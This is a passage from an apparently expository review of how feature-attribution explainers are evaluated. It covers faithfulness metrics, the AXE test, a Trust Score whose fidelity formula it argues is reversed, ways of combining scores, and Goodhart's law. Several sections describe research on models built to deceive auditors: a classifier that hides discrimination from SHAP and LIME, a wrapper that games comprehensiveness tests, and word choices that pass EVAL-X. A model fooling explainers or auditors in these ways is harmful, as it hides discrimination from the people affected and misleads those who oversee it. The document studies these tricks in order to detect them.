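LATEC is more useful for ruling explainers out. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP each ranked twelfth or lower on nine of the eleven faithfulness metrics. Their low ranks may be partly due to the units used, since both methods scored coarse squares while many of the metrics removed smaller units. LIME had the best mean rank for faithfulness on point clouds, where it could score individual points. The benchmark includes no tabular data, so it gives a lender no direct guidance on either method.

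The three complexity metrics agreed in every case, but Klein and colleagues trust them least. They agree because they share a flaw. All three ignore where pixels lie, so isolated pixels can score as simpler than one compact patch.

### More agreement on documents

*DocXEval* evaluates 13 explainers on four models and eight datasets, using 17 metrics. The models read documents such as forms and receipts, taking as input the text, its position on the page and sometimes an image of the page. To compare the metrics, the study calculates rank correlations across all combinations of explainer, model and dataset.

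The faithfulness estimate, faithfulness correlation, sufficiency and two scores based on deletion curves correlated strongly with one another. Some of this agreement is expected because the two deletion scores share a curve. One measures the drop along it, and the other measures the gap between it and a second curve. Sensitivity-N, which compares the summed attributions of random groups of features with the effect of removing them, correlated with the others at about 0.5 to 0.65. A correlation of 0.6 means that two sets of ranks share 36 per cent of their variance. Monotonicity correlation had only a weak relation to the faithfulness estimate and almost none to the rest.

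In *DocXEval*, infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any other faithfulness metric. Monotonicity is 1 if the output changes in a single direction throughout a sequence of alterations and 0 otherwise. A little noise was enough to break this pattern, so nearly every explanation scored 0. Infidelity was almost the same for every explainer except the two that use attention weights. Both metrics therefore varied too little to help anyone choose an explainer. *DocXEval* used one version of infidelity, which adds noise directly to the model's inputs, so its result may not apply to versions that use other changes.

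The greater agreement may come from the study's design. Before scoring, the study combined every explainer's attributions into the same units, whole words and image patches. The explainers and the removal tests also shared baselines, chosen because they disrupted the models least. These choices remove some accidental sources of conflict, but a poor baseline would affect several tests in the same way. Occlusion and Feature Ablation, which remove features much as the tests do, did especially well on faithfulness, though occlusion was only average on LATEC's images.

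Even when faithfulness tests agree on the best methods, those methods can explain the same model differently. *DocXEval* names occlusion, Integrated Gradients and raw attention (a transformer's own attention weights) as the best methods overall. When a model sorted scanned documents into types, up to 80 per cent of the top features under raw attention came from the page image, while Integrated Gradients gave most of the weight to the text. A developer who wanted to know whether the model read the words would get opposite answers from these two methods.

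### What a disagreement means

If two tests correlate strongly, the second adds little information, and a practitioner can often run just the faster one. In *DocXEval*, tests that remove features in order of attribution took about 3.1 seconds per document for classification, while tests that use random groups of features took 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. However, a faster substitute will also share the weaknesses of the test it replaces, so a suite needs at least one test that works differently.

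A low correlation is harder to interpret, because the tests may measure different properties or at least one of them may be mostly noise. A test's reliability is the correlation between its scores and its own scores on a repeat. According to a rule from psychometrics, the correlation between two tests cannot, on average, exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two faithfulness tests each have a reliability of 0.4, their correlation will be at most about 0.4, even if they measure exactly the same thing.

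Tomsett and colleagues did not check whether repeating a test gives the same result, because their explainers and network always gave the same output for the same input. But replacing pixels with random colours makes a test's results vary between runs, and the sampling in LIME and Kernel SHAP adds more variation. A practitioner can measure this variation by repeating a test with new random draws. If the ranking of the explainers changes, the test needs more samples before anyone compares it with another test.

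If two tests disagree even though each gives the same ranking on every repeat, the disagreement is not due to noise. The tests may measure different things, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do, in which case which one matters depends on what the explanation is for. One test may also be consistently wrong, and repeating it will not reveal the error.

Settings can also make a sound metric noisy. LATEC's sufficiency metric, which differs from the one for text, checks whether inputs with similar explanations receive the same label. It needs several inputs with each label. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so a sample of 50 photographs will almost never contain enough photographs with the same label. Klein and colleagues point out this problem themselves, but the metric still contributes one of the eleven ranks.

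### Testing the tests

The simplest check on a faithfulness test is the random control that the Quantus guidelines recommend. Tomsett and colleagues used 100 random pixel orders per photograph as well as the edge detector. A test may fail this check only because the explainer really is no better than random. Passing is also weak evidence that the test works, because a test that can distinguish SHAP from random numbers may still be unable to distinguish SHAP from LIME.

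MetaQuantus, a companion to the Quantus library, checks two further properties. A test's scores should hardly change after a slight alteration to the input or the model (noise resilience), but they should change after a severe one (reactivity to disruption). Both properties are necessary because a test that gives nearly every explanation 0, as *DocXEval*'s monotonicity metric does, is very resilient to noise but will not react to disruption.

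These checks can expose a test that is erratic or insensitive, but they can't establish that it measures faithfulness. Suppose a score didn't depend on the explanation at all and was just the model's confidence plus a fixed bonus for each explainer. It would barely change under slight noise, would usually fall when someone scrambled the model, and would always rank the explainers in the same order.

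To check whether a test gives the right explanation a high score, researchers need a model for which they already know that explanation. Such models are usually simple. Tomsett and colleagues tried artificial images with known answers, but made little use of them because the results did not resemble those from more complex models and data. Rawal and colleagues point out that many benchmarks using linear models compare only the order or signs of the attributions with those of the coefficients. These benchmarks treat a model with coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01 as having the same correct answer as one with 0.99 and 0.98, although the second feature has little effect in one and almost as much as the first feature in the other.

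### A test that uses only real inputs

Rawal and colleagues propose a different kind of test, called AXE, based on three principles. A test should allow the best explanation to differ between inputs (local contextualization) and between models (model relativism), and it should ignore how the model behaves on artificial inputs unlike the real data (on-manifold evaluation).

The third principle rules out most of the tests above. Rawal and colleagues object that a test that alters inputs inherently favours one explainer, as Yeh and colleagues proved for infidelity. With random noise and squared errors, for example, the explainer that scores best is a form of LIME. The objection applies less directly to PGI, the test Rawal and colleagues mainly criticise, because PGI uses only the list of top features and does not predict any output from the attributions.

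AXE asks instead whether the features that an explanation names are enough to guess the model's output from other real cases. For a credit applicant, the procedure would be:

1. Take the features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the applicants in the dataset who are most similar on those features alone.
3. Use the model's decisions for these neighbours to guess its decision for the applicant.
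4. Repeat for every applicant, each with their own explanation, and report how often the guess is right.

The tester must choose how many features and neighbours to use, or can average over different numbers of features.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model whose output depends only on whether the first of two features is positive. The data form four clusters, centred on 2 or −2 for each feature. For an input at (2, 2), an explanation that marks the first feature as important scores about 1 on AXE, because the neighbours found using that feature have the same output. An explanation that marks the second feature scores about 0.5, because half the neighbours have the other output. Both explanations score zero on PGI until the noise is large enough to make the first feature negative, and by then many of the altered inputs no longer resemble the data.

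They also applied AXE to the diabetes prediction on which four explainers had disagreed, using four features and five neighbours. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. They conclude that SHAP is the most useful of the four for predicting the model's behaviour. But with five neighbours, the gap between SHAP and Integrated Gradients is one patient. AXE also ignores signs, so it cannot show whether the patient's body-mass index counted for or against the diagnosis, which the explainers had also disagreed about.

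### Catching a model built to deceive

The main evidence for AXE comes from models whose important features are already known. Rawal and colleagues used an existing attack that builds a discriminatory model and hides the discrimination from SHAP or LIME. The model uses a protected characteristic, such as gender or race, for decisions about real people, but it uses one or two harmless "foil" features on the artificial inputs that explainers create, so the explanation highlights the foils instead.

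They compared explanations that named the protected feature with explanations that named a foil, using ten such models built from data on credit, criminal defendants and crime in American communities. A good test should score the first kind higher. AXE did so for all ten models, PGI for seven and PGU for three. PGI's result is weaker than it looks, because on all four models of criminal defendants it scored features that were neither protected nor foils higher on average than the protected one.

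This evidence gives an auditor looking for concealed discrimination good reason to prefer AXE to PGI. However, the experiment suits AXE especially well, because the attack makes the model behave differently on artificial inputs, which AXE never uses. The model does respond to the foils on some of those inputs, so PGI's result is correct for them. The experiment also compared only explanations that named a single feature, so it doesn't show whether AXE can rank SHAP against LIME on an ordinary model.

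AXE also assumes that the model uses any feature that predicts its output. Suppose a lender's model relies only on income, and postcode tracks income closely. Applicants with similar postcodes will mostly receive the same decision, so an explanation that names postcode will score almost as well as one that names income. If the protected characteristic in a fairness audit had a close proxy among the permitted features, a misleading explanation could pass by naming the proxy. Changing the postcode and running the model again would reveal the error, but AXE rules out artificial inputs of this kind.

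Uneven outcomes also raise the scores of poor explanations. If a model approves 95 per cent of applicants, the neighbours will nearly always be approved whichever features the explanation names. Random explanations would then score about 0.95 on average, leaving little room for a good explainer to do better. To address this, a tester could report the scores for refused applicants separately.

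## Whether several scores can be combined into one

An explainer can do well on robustness and badly on faithfulness, and faithfulness tests often disagree with one another. A practitioner could still measure several properties and combine the scores into one, which would make explainers as easy to rank as astuteness alone does.

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose a Trust Score that does this:

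T = αR + βF, where α + β = 1

R is robustness, F is fidelity (their word for faithfulness), and α and β are the weights. In earlier work on food security in Madagascar, they had found that SHAP and LIME often gave different explanations for nearly identical inputs.

### How the Trust Score works

To measure R, the tester runs the explainer on the original input and on ten copies with random noise added, then rescales each set of attributions to add up to 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the proportions for each noisy copy differ from those for the original, and R is 1 minus the average divergence. Because of the rescaling, multiplying every attribution by ten doesn't change R, so the score avoids astuteness's problem with scale.

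To measure F, the tester replaces the k highest-ranked features with their averages and calculates

F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|

The final F is the mean for k = 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82.

Ralinirina and colleagues tried the score on one dataset of 253 records from the regions of Madagascar. Each record has 83 features, such as rainfall and market prices, and the models predict one of four levels of chronic malnutrition. Only three records belong to the mildest level. The audit covered 30 test records. In the table, F is the average of the five values in the paper. The last column gives the Trust Score recalculated with 1 − F in place of F.

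| Model and explainer | R | F | Trust Score, α = 0.5 | With 1 − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.902 | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.552 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.700 | 0.813 | 0.756 | 0.443 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.799 | 0.679 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.658 | 0.621 | 0.640 | 0.518 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.694 | 0.764 | 0.729 | 0.465 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.738 | 0.885 | 0.812 | 0.427 |

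The last column is there because the formula for F seems to be the wrong way round. The formula gives exactly 1 when removing the top features changes nothing, yet the paper says that an F near 1 means removing them noticeably shifts the prediction. The results also fit the formula rather than the description. For LIME on the neural network, F is 0.984 with three features removed and 0.734 with 82 removed, as expected if F falls when the output changes more. The 0.984 therefore means that removing LIME's top three features moved the output by less than 2 per cent, but Ralinirina and colleagues take it as evidence that those features are important to the network.

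With F reversed, SHAP scores higher than LIME on all three models, and SHAP on XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) moves from third place to first. Ralinirina and colleagues report that regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, raised the Trust Score for all six pairs, but with F reversed, regularisation lowers the score or leaves it about the same.

Even with the sign corrected, F would distinguish poorly between explainers. Removing 82 of 83 features has almost the same effect whichever feature remains, and SHAP and LIME differ by at most 0.001 at that level on every model. A fifth of F therefore barely depends on the explainer.

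### Full marks for an empty explanation

SHAP on XGBoost has the highest robustness in the study, but on some records it gave every feature an attribution of zero. Rescaling such a list to add up to 1 would mean dividing by zero, so Ralinirina and colleagues first add 0.0000000001 to every attribution, which turns the 83 zeros into 83 equal shares. If the noisy copies of the record also receive zeros, their shares are identical, the divergence is zero and R is exactly 1. An explanation with no information then gets the best possible robustness score, as a constant explainer does.

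Ralinirina and colleagues disclose this fix, mark the affected Trust Score with an asterisk and call the zeros "a genuine finding, not a bug", on the grounds that the framework detects uninformative explanations. But the failed division exposed the zeros, and the fix removes that warning. The pair still gets a Trust Score of 0.799, higher than three of the other five. The researchers do not report how many of the 30 records had empty explanations, so readers cannot tell how much of the 0.978 comes from them.

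The suggested explanation for the zeros, that the model was so certain that no feature mattered, is also doubtful. SHAP's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, so they should all be zero only if the two are equal or the effects cancel. A confident prediction is usually far from the baseline. The zeros may instead come from explaining the probability of a level that the model almost never predicts, or from a software failure. Either way, an auditor should count empty explanations separately instead of giving them a robustness score.

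F, as printed, does not detect an explainer that always names the same irrelevant features. Such an explainer would have an R of 1, and removing those features would leave the output unchanged, so F would also be 1.

### What the weights assume

Ralinirina and colleagues weight the two properties equally by default and say that no setting is universally correct. They suggest a higher α when the readers are non-technical staff, for whom stability may matter more, and a higher β when a regulator needs an accurate account of the model. They are right that explicit weights make the trade-off visible. Their advice about non-technical staff is less convincing, because these readers are the least able to notice when a stable explanation is false.

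A small change in the weights can reverse the ranking of two explainers. In an invented example, explainer A has a robustness of 0.95 and a faithfulness F of 0.40, while B has 0.60 and 0.70. (Here and below, a high F means a faithful explanation.) A has the higher total when α, the weight on robustness, is above about 0.46, so it wins at 0.5 and loses at 0.45. A lender cannot work out from general advice about audiences which of those two weights to use.

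The result can also depend on the unit of measurement. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can be calculated with base-2 or natural logarithms, and the paper does not say which it uses. Natural logarithms make every divergence about 31 per cent smaller. If the two robustness scores above came from base-2 logarithms, switching would raise A's to 0.97 and B's to 0.72. At equal weights, A's total would go from 0.675 to 0.683 and B's from 0.650 to 0.711, so B would win even though neither explainer had changed. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), a paper on benchmarks for language models, makes the general point that averaging scores treats different metrics as if they were the same kind of quantity.

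### Four rules for the same explainers

Two more invented candidates are C, with a robustness of 0.50 and a faithfulness of 0.80, and a constant explainer, with a robustness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0. The table shows the results of applying four rules to all the candidates.

| Explainer | R | F | Weighted sum, α = 0.5 | Weighted sum, α = 0.7 | Mean rank | F at least 0.5, then highest R | Undominated |
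|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.785 | 2.5 | out | yes |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.650 | 0.630 | 2.5 | first | yes |
| C | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.650 | 0.590 | 2.5 | second | yes |
| Constant | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 2.5 | out | yes |

A weighted sum lets a gain in one property offset a loss in another at a fixed rate. At α = 0.7, a gain of 0.1 in robustness offsets a loss of 0.23 in faithfulness, however little faithfulness is left. The constant explainer therefore scores 0.70, higher than B and C, even though its explanations provide no information about the model.

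Mean rank gives a one-place difference the same weight on every test, whether the gap between the explainers' scores is tiny or huge. Here it ties all four explainers, including the constant one. With two tests, this always happens when the two rankings are exact opposites.

With a minimum threshold, high robustness cannot make up for faithfulness below the minimum. B and C both pass, and the rule in the table gives no credit for faithfulness above the minimum, so B beats C on robustness alone. This is the only one of the four rules that reliably excludes the constant explainer, but the threshold is hard to choose and can change the winner. If the minimum were 0.35, A would win. One defensible minimum is the score of a random explanation plus a margin for sampling error.

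The last rule drops an explainer only if another is at least as good on every test and better on at least one. It requires no assumption about how to trade robustness for faithfulness, but it often fails to single out one explainer. Here it keeps all four candidates, because no other explainer is as robust as the constant one. Adding tests makes this problem worse. If ten tests ranked two explainers independently, one would beat the other on all ten in only about 1 in 500 cases.

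*A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski, 2024) combines the last two rules. A counterfactual explains a decision by describing a change to the input that would alter the decision, such as a smaller loan. Stępka and colleagues ran nine methods on one person from an income dataset and obtained 82 counterfactuals. They removed five that did not change the model's decision and 18 that required a different race, sex or native country. Of the remaining 59, 46 were dominated by others on closeness to the original, realism and how firmly they belonged to the new class, which left 13.

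To choose among these counterfactuals, they imagine an ideal one with the best value on each measure and pick the real one closest to it. They reject weights because satisfactory ones are hard to choose and because non-experts cannot easily compare quality measures. But the distance to the ideal also depends on weights, and their version gives the three rescaled measures equal weight.

The first two filters work well because their thresholds are obvious. One checks whether a counterfactual changes the decision, and the other rules out counterfactuals that require altering something a person can't change, such as race. Faithfulness scores for attributions have no such obvious threshold.

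### Adding or dropping a candidate

Under mean rank, A and B tie when they are the only candidates, but adding a third explainer that nobody would use can decide which of them wins. Suppose the third has a robustness of 0.70 and a faithfulness of 0.30, which is worse than A on both. It ranks second on robustness and pushes B down to third, so A wins with a mean rank of 1.5 to B's 2. If the third instead has 0.50 and 0.55, which is worse than B on both, B wins. Klein and colleagues' ranking of 17 explainers has the same weakness.

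Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show how common this is in benchmarks for language models. They ranked 15 models by their mean rank on accuracy, speed and output length, then added a sixteenth that was less accurate than all the others. Adding it reversed the order of two models near the top on questions about world history. They found such reversals in 44 of 57 subjects. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) warns that a significance test based on mean ranks has the same flaw, and recommends tests that use only the two methods being compared.

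Explainers can be compared two at a time, with preference given to the one that wins on more tests, but these preferences can form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found cases in 51 of the 57 subjects where one model beat a second on most metrics, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. Arrow's theorem, a result from voting theory, shows that with three or more explainers, no rule based on rankings can meet four conditions at once. The rule would have to turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, compare two explainers without regard to the others, and avoid letting a single test determine the result.

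Gordienko and colleagues point out that real metrics do not produce every possible set of rankings. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they checked, the rankings had a structure that rules out circles on all 57 subjects. A practitioner with a handful of explainers can check directly whether a circle occurs.

A weighted sum of raw scores avoids both problems, because each total depends only on that explainer's own scores. It loses this advantage if the tester first rescales each test's scores so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. With A and B alone, rescaling gives each a total of 0.5. Adding the constant explainer raises A's total to 0.72 and leaves B's at 0.5.

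Dropping a test can change a combined ranking as much as dropping a candidate. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed a ranking of more than 4,500 language models based on six benchmarks, two of which were nearly redundant. Removing one of those two moved the leader to fourth place, and the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights. Similarly, a suite with three deletion tests counts deletion three times in the combined score.

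### Combining explanations instead of scores

Another approach is to keep every explainer and take a weighted average of the attributions. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) choose the weights separately for each prediction. Their method finds the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that give the lowest infidelity, the lowest average sensitivity (here, the mean squared change in the attributions under small noise), or the lowest sum of the two.

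The hypothetical lender's formula shows that a weighted average of two attributions can have lower infidelity than either one alone. When the three possible removals count equally, SHAP's attributions of 1.5 and 1.5 have an infidelity of 1.5, and occlusion's 3 and 3 have an infidelity of 3. An average that gives SHAP twice the weight of occlusion produces the best possible attribution, 2 and 2, with an infidelity of 1. SHAP underestimates the effect of removing one feature and occlusion overestimates the effect of removing both, so their errors partly cancel.

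Decker and colleagues prove the general version:

infidelity of the mixture = weighted average infidelity of the parts − how much their predictions differ

In the example, the weighted average is 2 and the second term is 1. The second term is never negative, so a mixture is at least as good as the weighted average of its parts. The mixture can still be worse than its best part. If the tester only removes both features together, SHAP has an infidelity of 0 and occlusion has an infidelity of 9. An equal mixture has an infidelity of 2.25, which is better than the average of 4.5 but worse than SHAP alone.

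The best possible weights avoid this because all the weight can go to one explainer, but the tester has to estimate the weights from a sample of perturbations. A second theorem limits how far the estimated weights can fall short of the best ones, and this limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. With seven explainers, 95 per cent confidence and the 50 samples used in the experiments, the limit is more than three times the largest possible shortfall, and it would take a sample of several hundred for the limit to rule anything out.

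The experiments are therefore better evidence than the second theorem. Decker and colleagues explained each network's predictions on 500 photographs and scored the explanations on 200 new perturbations. The table shows results for two of the networks. Lower scores are better, and the sensitivity and infidelity columns use different sets of seven explainers.

| Explanation | ResNet18, sensitivity | MobileNetV2, sensitivity | ResNet18, infidelity | MobileNetV2, infidelity |
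|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single explainer | 0.483 | 0.747 | 2.916 | 0.478 |
| Plain average | 0.529 | 0.586 | 2.928 | 0.479 |
| Weights chosen for robustness | 0.410 | 0.505 | 2.956 | 0.483 |
| Weights chosen for faithfulness | 0.471 | 0.792 | 2.595 | 0.443 |
| Weights chosen for both | 0.427 | 0.536 | 2.729 | 0.467 |

Choosing the weights to improve either faithfulness or stability improved that property in every case, sometimes at the expense of the other. On MobileNetV2, the mixture built for faithfulness was less stable than the best single explainer. The mixture built for both properties was a good compromise. A plain average, without chosen weights, was less faithful than the best single explainer, as measured by infidelity, on all five networks in the faithfulness experiment.

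The gains did not carry over to every faithfulness test. On ROAD, a pixel-removal test, the mixture built for robustness did best, and the one built for faithfulness did slightly worse overall than the plain average. Lowering infidelity made the explanations better at predicting the particular changes used to choose the weights, but only partly better at finding the pixels that mattered on ROAD.

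The method also has limits that matter for a refusal notice. Decker and colleagues drop the signs of the attributions before combining them, so an applicant cannot learn from the result whether income helped or hurt. The weights varied between photographs, often over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, but the formula for sensitivity holds them fixed while the input changes. Two similar applicants would each get their own weights, so their explanations could differ more than the sensitivity score indicates. Choosing weights for both properties took 8 to 39 seconds per image.

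Decker and colleagues warn that a weakness shared by all the explainers will remain in the mixture, so they recommend a diverse set. In a small test, combining gradient-based explainers with ones that alter the input gave better robustness and faithfulness than either kind alone. But if robustness were the only goal, a constant explainer should not be included, because it would receive all the weight.

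### Newer mixtures

Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, use combined scores to decide how much each explainer contributes to a combined explanation. They mix LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which looks for a rule that almost guarantees the same prediction for similar inputs. The method has three steps:

1. Score each explainer on complexity, faithfulness and stability, which here means how little its ranking changes when it is fitted to noisy training data.
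2. Turn the three scores into one weight. One version divides an explainer's distance from an imaginary worst candidate by the sum of its distances from the worst and the best.
3. Give each feature points from each explainer according to its rank, multiply the points by the explainer's weight, and add them up.

They mainly wanted the mixture never to be the worst on any measure. They compared it with its three components on five datasets, using five or ten predictions from each, and reported that it performed consistently well. But on one of the three credit datasets, its average rank for faithfulness was the worst under one way of setting the weights and tied for worst under the other. SHAP alone was more stable than the mixture on every dataset.

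The mixture did best on complexity, but that is a weak basis for preferring it because the measure uses only the ranks of the features. Any two complete rankings without ties contain the same ranks in a different order, so the score can differ only when some features tie. The result also depends heavily on how the rankings are merged. When Chatterjee and colleagues replaced the weighted sum in the third step with majority voting, the mixture went from first or second on complexity to last on all five datasets.

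Some combined scores leave out faithfulness. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) scores six attribution methods on two kinds of stability and on sparseness, then trains a network to reproduce the weighted average of their attributions. An explainer that marked the same single feature for every input would do very well on all three scores. *MESD* (2026) lets users set the weights or optimise them to reflect each explainer's reliability, but someone must still decide how to measure reliability.

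Other researchers average over models instead of explainers. Vascotto and colleagues take a plain average of attributions from several models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) studies features so closely correlated that separately trained models may rely on either one. Averaging over many such models gives these features equal attributions, and the paper proves that, for the same number of models, no other method that treats them equally ranks the remaining features more reliably. Averaging suits a scientist who wants to know which features matter in general. But a rejected applicant needs an explanation of the one model that made the decision, and that model may have relied entirely on one of the correlated features.

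## What happens when explainers are optimised for a score

A score can measure quality well until people start trying to raise it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Schuff and colleagues give its usual wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

There are three ways to get a higher score for an explanation. A practitioner can select the best-scoring explainer from a list, a developer can build an explainer that maximises the score, and whoever controls the model can alter it so that the same explanations score higher. Most of the evidence concerns building explainers and altering models, although most practitioners only select an explainer.

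Selecting among explainers by score is the least risky form of optimisation because nobody designed the candidates to fit the test. The main danger is that the winner scored highest partly by luck. If ten explainers are equally good and their scores differ only through sampling error, the winner's score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. Trying 50 combinations of explainer, baseline and settings raises that to about 2.2. Scoring the winner again on fresh inputs removes this exaggeration, but it doesn't help if the test is faulty.

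Schuff and colleagues looked for Goodhart's law on the leaderboard for question-answering systems whose scores had matched human ratings poorly. For each 12-month window of submissions, they correlated leaderboard scores with the ratings. The correlations fell from moderate to weak, and some became negative. This fits Goodhart's law, but they had ratings for only ten systems over about three years, so a typical window held three or four. Later systems may also have scored close to one another, which can lower a correlation even if the score is as valid as before.

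### Altering the model

Comprehensiveness tests remove the words that an explanation names and sufficiency tests keep only those words. Neither kind of input looks like ordinary writing, so a second network can learn to recognise both. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, used such a network as a wrapper around a text classifier. It handles each type of input differently:

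- For an ordinary text, it returns the original model's output.
- For the named words alone, it returns a confidence of 1 in the label that the explanation was for.
- For a text without the named words, it returns a confidence of 0 in that label.

The table shows results on Movies, a collection of film reviews. Each explanation highlighted a tenth of the words. Hsia and colleagues reverse the usual sign of sufficiency, so a higher score is better in every column.

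| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed the same, but random words scored higher on comprehensiveness than LIME had on the original model. Sufficiency changed little because the original model was already confident when it saw only the words named in the explanation. On BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the wrapper raised the sum of LIME's two scores from 0.16 to 1.00, the highest possible total. The paper's figures for random words are identical on Movies and BoolQ, so one set may be a copying error.

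Using the two tests together did not prevent this, and adding up the scores shows why. Let f(x) be the model's confidence in its prediction for the full text and e the named words:

( f(e) − f(x) ) + ( f(x) − f(x without e) ) = f(e) − f(x without e)

The confidence for the ordinary text cancels out, so the total depends only on the model's responses to two fragments that no user would submit. The wrapper controls both responses.

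The high scores are accurate in one sense, because the wrapped model does lose confidence when the named words are missing. But it also loses confidence when the named words are random, and a reader wants to know how the model treats whole reviews. The trick is also limited because the wrapper takes its explanations from the original model. An auditor who ran LIME on the wrapped model might get different explanations, since LIME also deletes words.

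Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a test for systems in which one part picks words from a text and another predicts the label from those words alone. The first part could pass the label to the second in code, for example by picking a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. To detect this, EVAL-X uses an independent network, trained on randomly masked texts, to predict the label from the picked words. If that network's accuracy is more than about 10 points below the system's own, the words are probably a code.

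Hsia and colleagues passed this test using nothing about the model except its predicted label. They picked the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With 100 words, the independent network was right 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 per cent for the model. Ten words were enough to pass, at 83.7 per cent, but five were not. The words are good evidence for the label but contain no information about how the model reached it.

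### Searching for the highest score

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, draw nearly the opposite lesson. They suggest that if a test defines what a good explanation is, we could search for the explanation that maximises its score instead of using LIME and hoping for a high one. They call such tests solvable because an explainer can calculate the score itself, using only the model, the input and the explanation.

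Their target is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, using the original sign convention and averaging each over every possible number of named words. The result depends only on how the explanation ranks the words. An average sentence in their data has 19 words, which can be ranked in about 10¹⁷ ways, too many to check. They use beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial rankings:

1. Try each word as the most important and calculate its contribution to the score.
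2. Keep the 100 best partial rankings, or all of them if there are fewer.
3. Extend each one with every remaining word in turn, and again keep the best 100.
4. Repeat until every word has a rank, then return the best ranking.

They tested the search on one model that classifies sentences from film reviews. They set the search to maximise only the score in the first row of the table. The other four rows show results from other tests.

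| Test | Beam search | LIME | Occlusion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency (high is good) | 0.720 | 0.649 | 0.469 | 0.006 |
| Label changes when the top word is removed (high is good) | 25.0% | 25.5% | 26.4% | 3.4% |
| Share of words removed before the label changes (low is good) | 25.2% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 72.3% |
| Rank correlation with the effects of single removals (high is good) | 0.438 | 0.527 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
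| Steady rise as words are inserted (high is good) | 0.423 | 0.342 | 0.396 | 0.599 |

Beam search scored clearly better than the other methods on the metric it optimised, and it took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. Keeping only one partial ranking at each step cut the time to 0.4 seconds and still gave a score of 0.697.

The explainer optimised for comprehensiveness scored best on one of the four other tests, which measures the share of words removed before the label changes. That test is closely related to comprehensiveness because both remove words in the same order. LIME did better than the optimised explainer on two of the other three tests.

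Random explanations scored best on the last test, which Zhou and Shah traced to a flaw in the test. It inserts words from least to most important and treats a steady rise in the model's confidence as the sign of a good explanation. But a correct explanation ranks words that count against the prediction lowest, so confidence should fall before it rises. An earlier fix ignored features with negative attributions, but an explainer can exploit this by lowering every attribution until only the top word has a non-negative one.

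Zhou and Shah found that explanations optimised for one pair of scores did not do badly on related tests, but lost most of their advantage there. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the findings largely dispel the worry about Goodhart's law.

Zhou and Shah also checked the explanations against known answers. They gave reviews random labels, revealed each label by inserting words or sentences or by swapping common words such as "a" and "the", and trained models on the results. A model had to use these clues to be accurate. Beam search found the largest share of the clue words, alone or tied, in three of six versions. SHAP found more than beam search when the clues were swapped words. Zhou and Shah point out that an explainer cannot solve this test by searching, because only the tester knows where the clues are.

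Zhou and Shah argue more broadly that every test defines an explainer, the one that maximises its score, and that every explainer defines a test, which measures how close an explanation is to that explainer's own. SHAP would therefore get a perfect score on the test defined by SHAP. Infidelity is a less artificial example, since each choice of perturbation favours a different explainer. Ranking first on a test therefore means little without a separate reason to care about that test. Zhou and Shah would look for that reason in practice, by measuring whether an explanation improves debugging, auditing or decisions.

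This is compatible with what Hsia and colleagues found, because Zhou and Shah did not change the model. With a fixed model, an explanation can score well on comprehensiveness only if removing the words it identifies lowers the model's confidence. The search might still exploit the model's odd responses to particular fragments, so Zhou and Shah randomly reordered the rankings to test whether the scores would collapse. Beam search kept its lead on comprehensiveness even after heavy reordering. Someone who controls the model can create odd responses instead of searching for them.

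### Training an explainer on ten tests

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding et al., 2025) extends the idea from two tests to ten. It runs up to 14 existing explainers on each input, discards near-duplicates and scores the remaining explanations on all ten faithfulness tests. It then trains a neural network to imitate the explanations that pass a threshold on every test. Later training puts more weight on making the summed attributions for groups of features correlate with the effects of removing those groups.

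DeepFaith had a better average rank across the ten tests than the existing explainers in ten of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tied for best in the other two. The combinations covered images, text and tables.

This comparison used new inputs but the same ten tests that had filtered the training examples. These tests are also of only two kinds. Four measure the correlation between summed attributions and the effects of removing features, including a version of infidelity that uses this correlation instead of a squared gap. The other six track the output as features are removed or restored in order of importance. LIME and Kernel SHAP were also weak competitors because they had only ten altered inputs per explanation, too few to determine a separate weight for every word in a long review.

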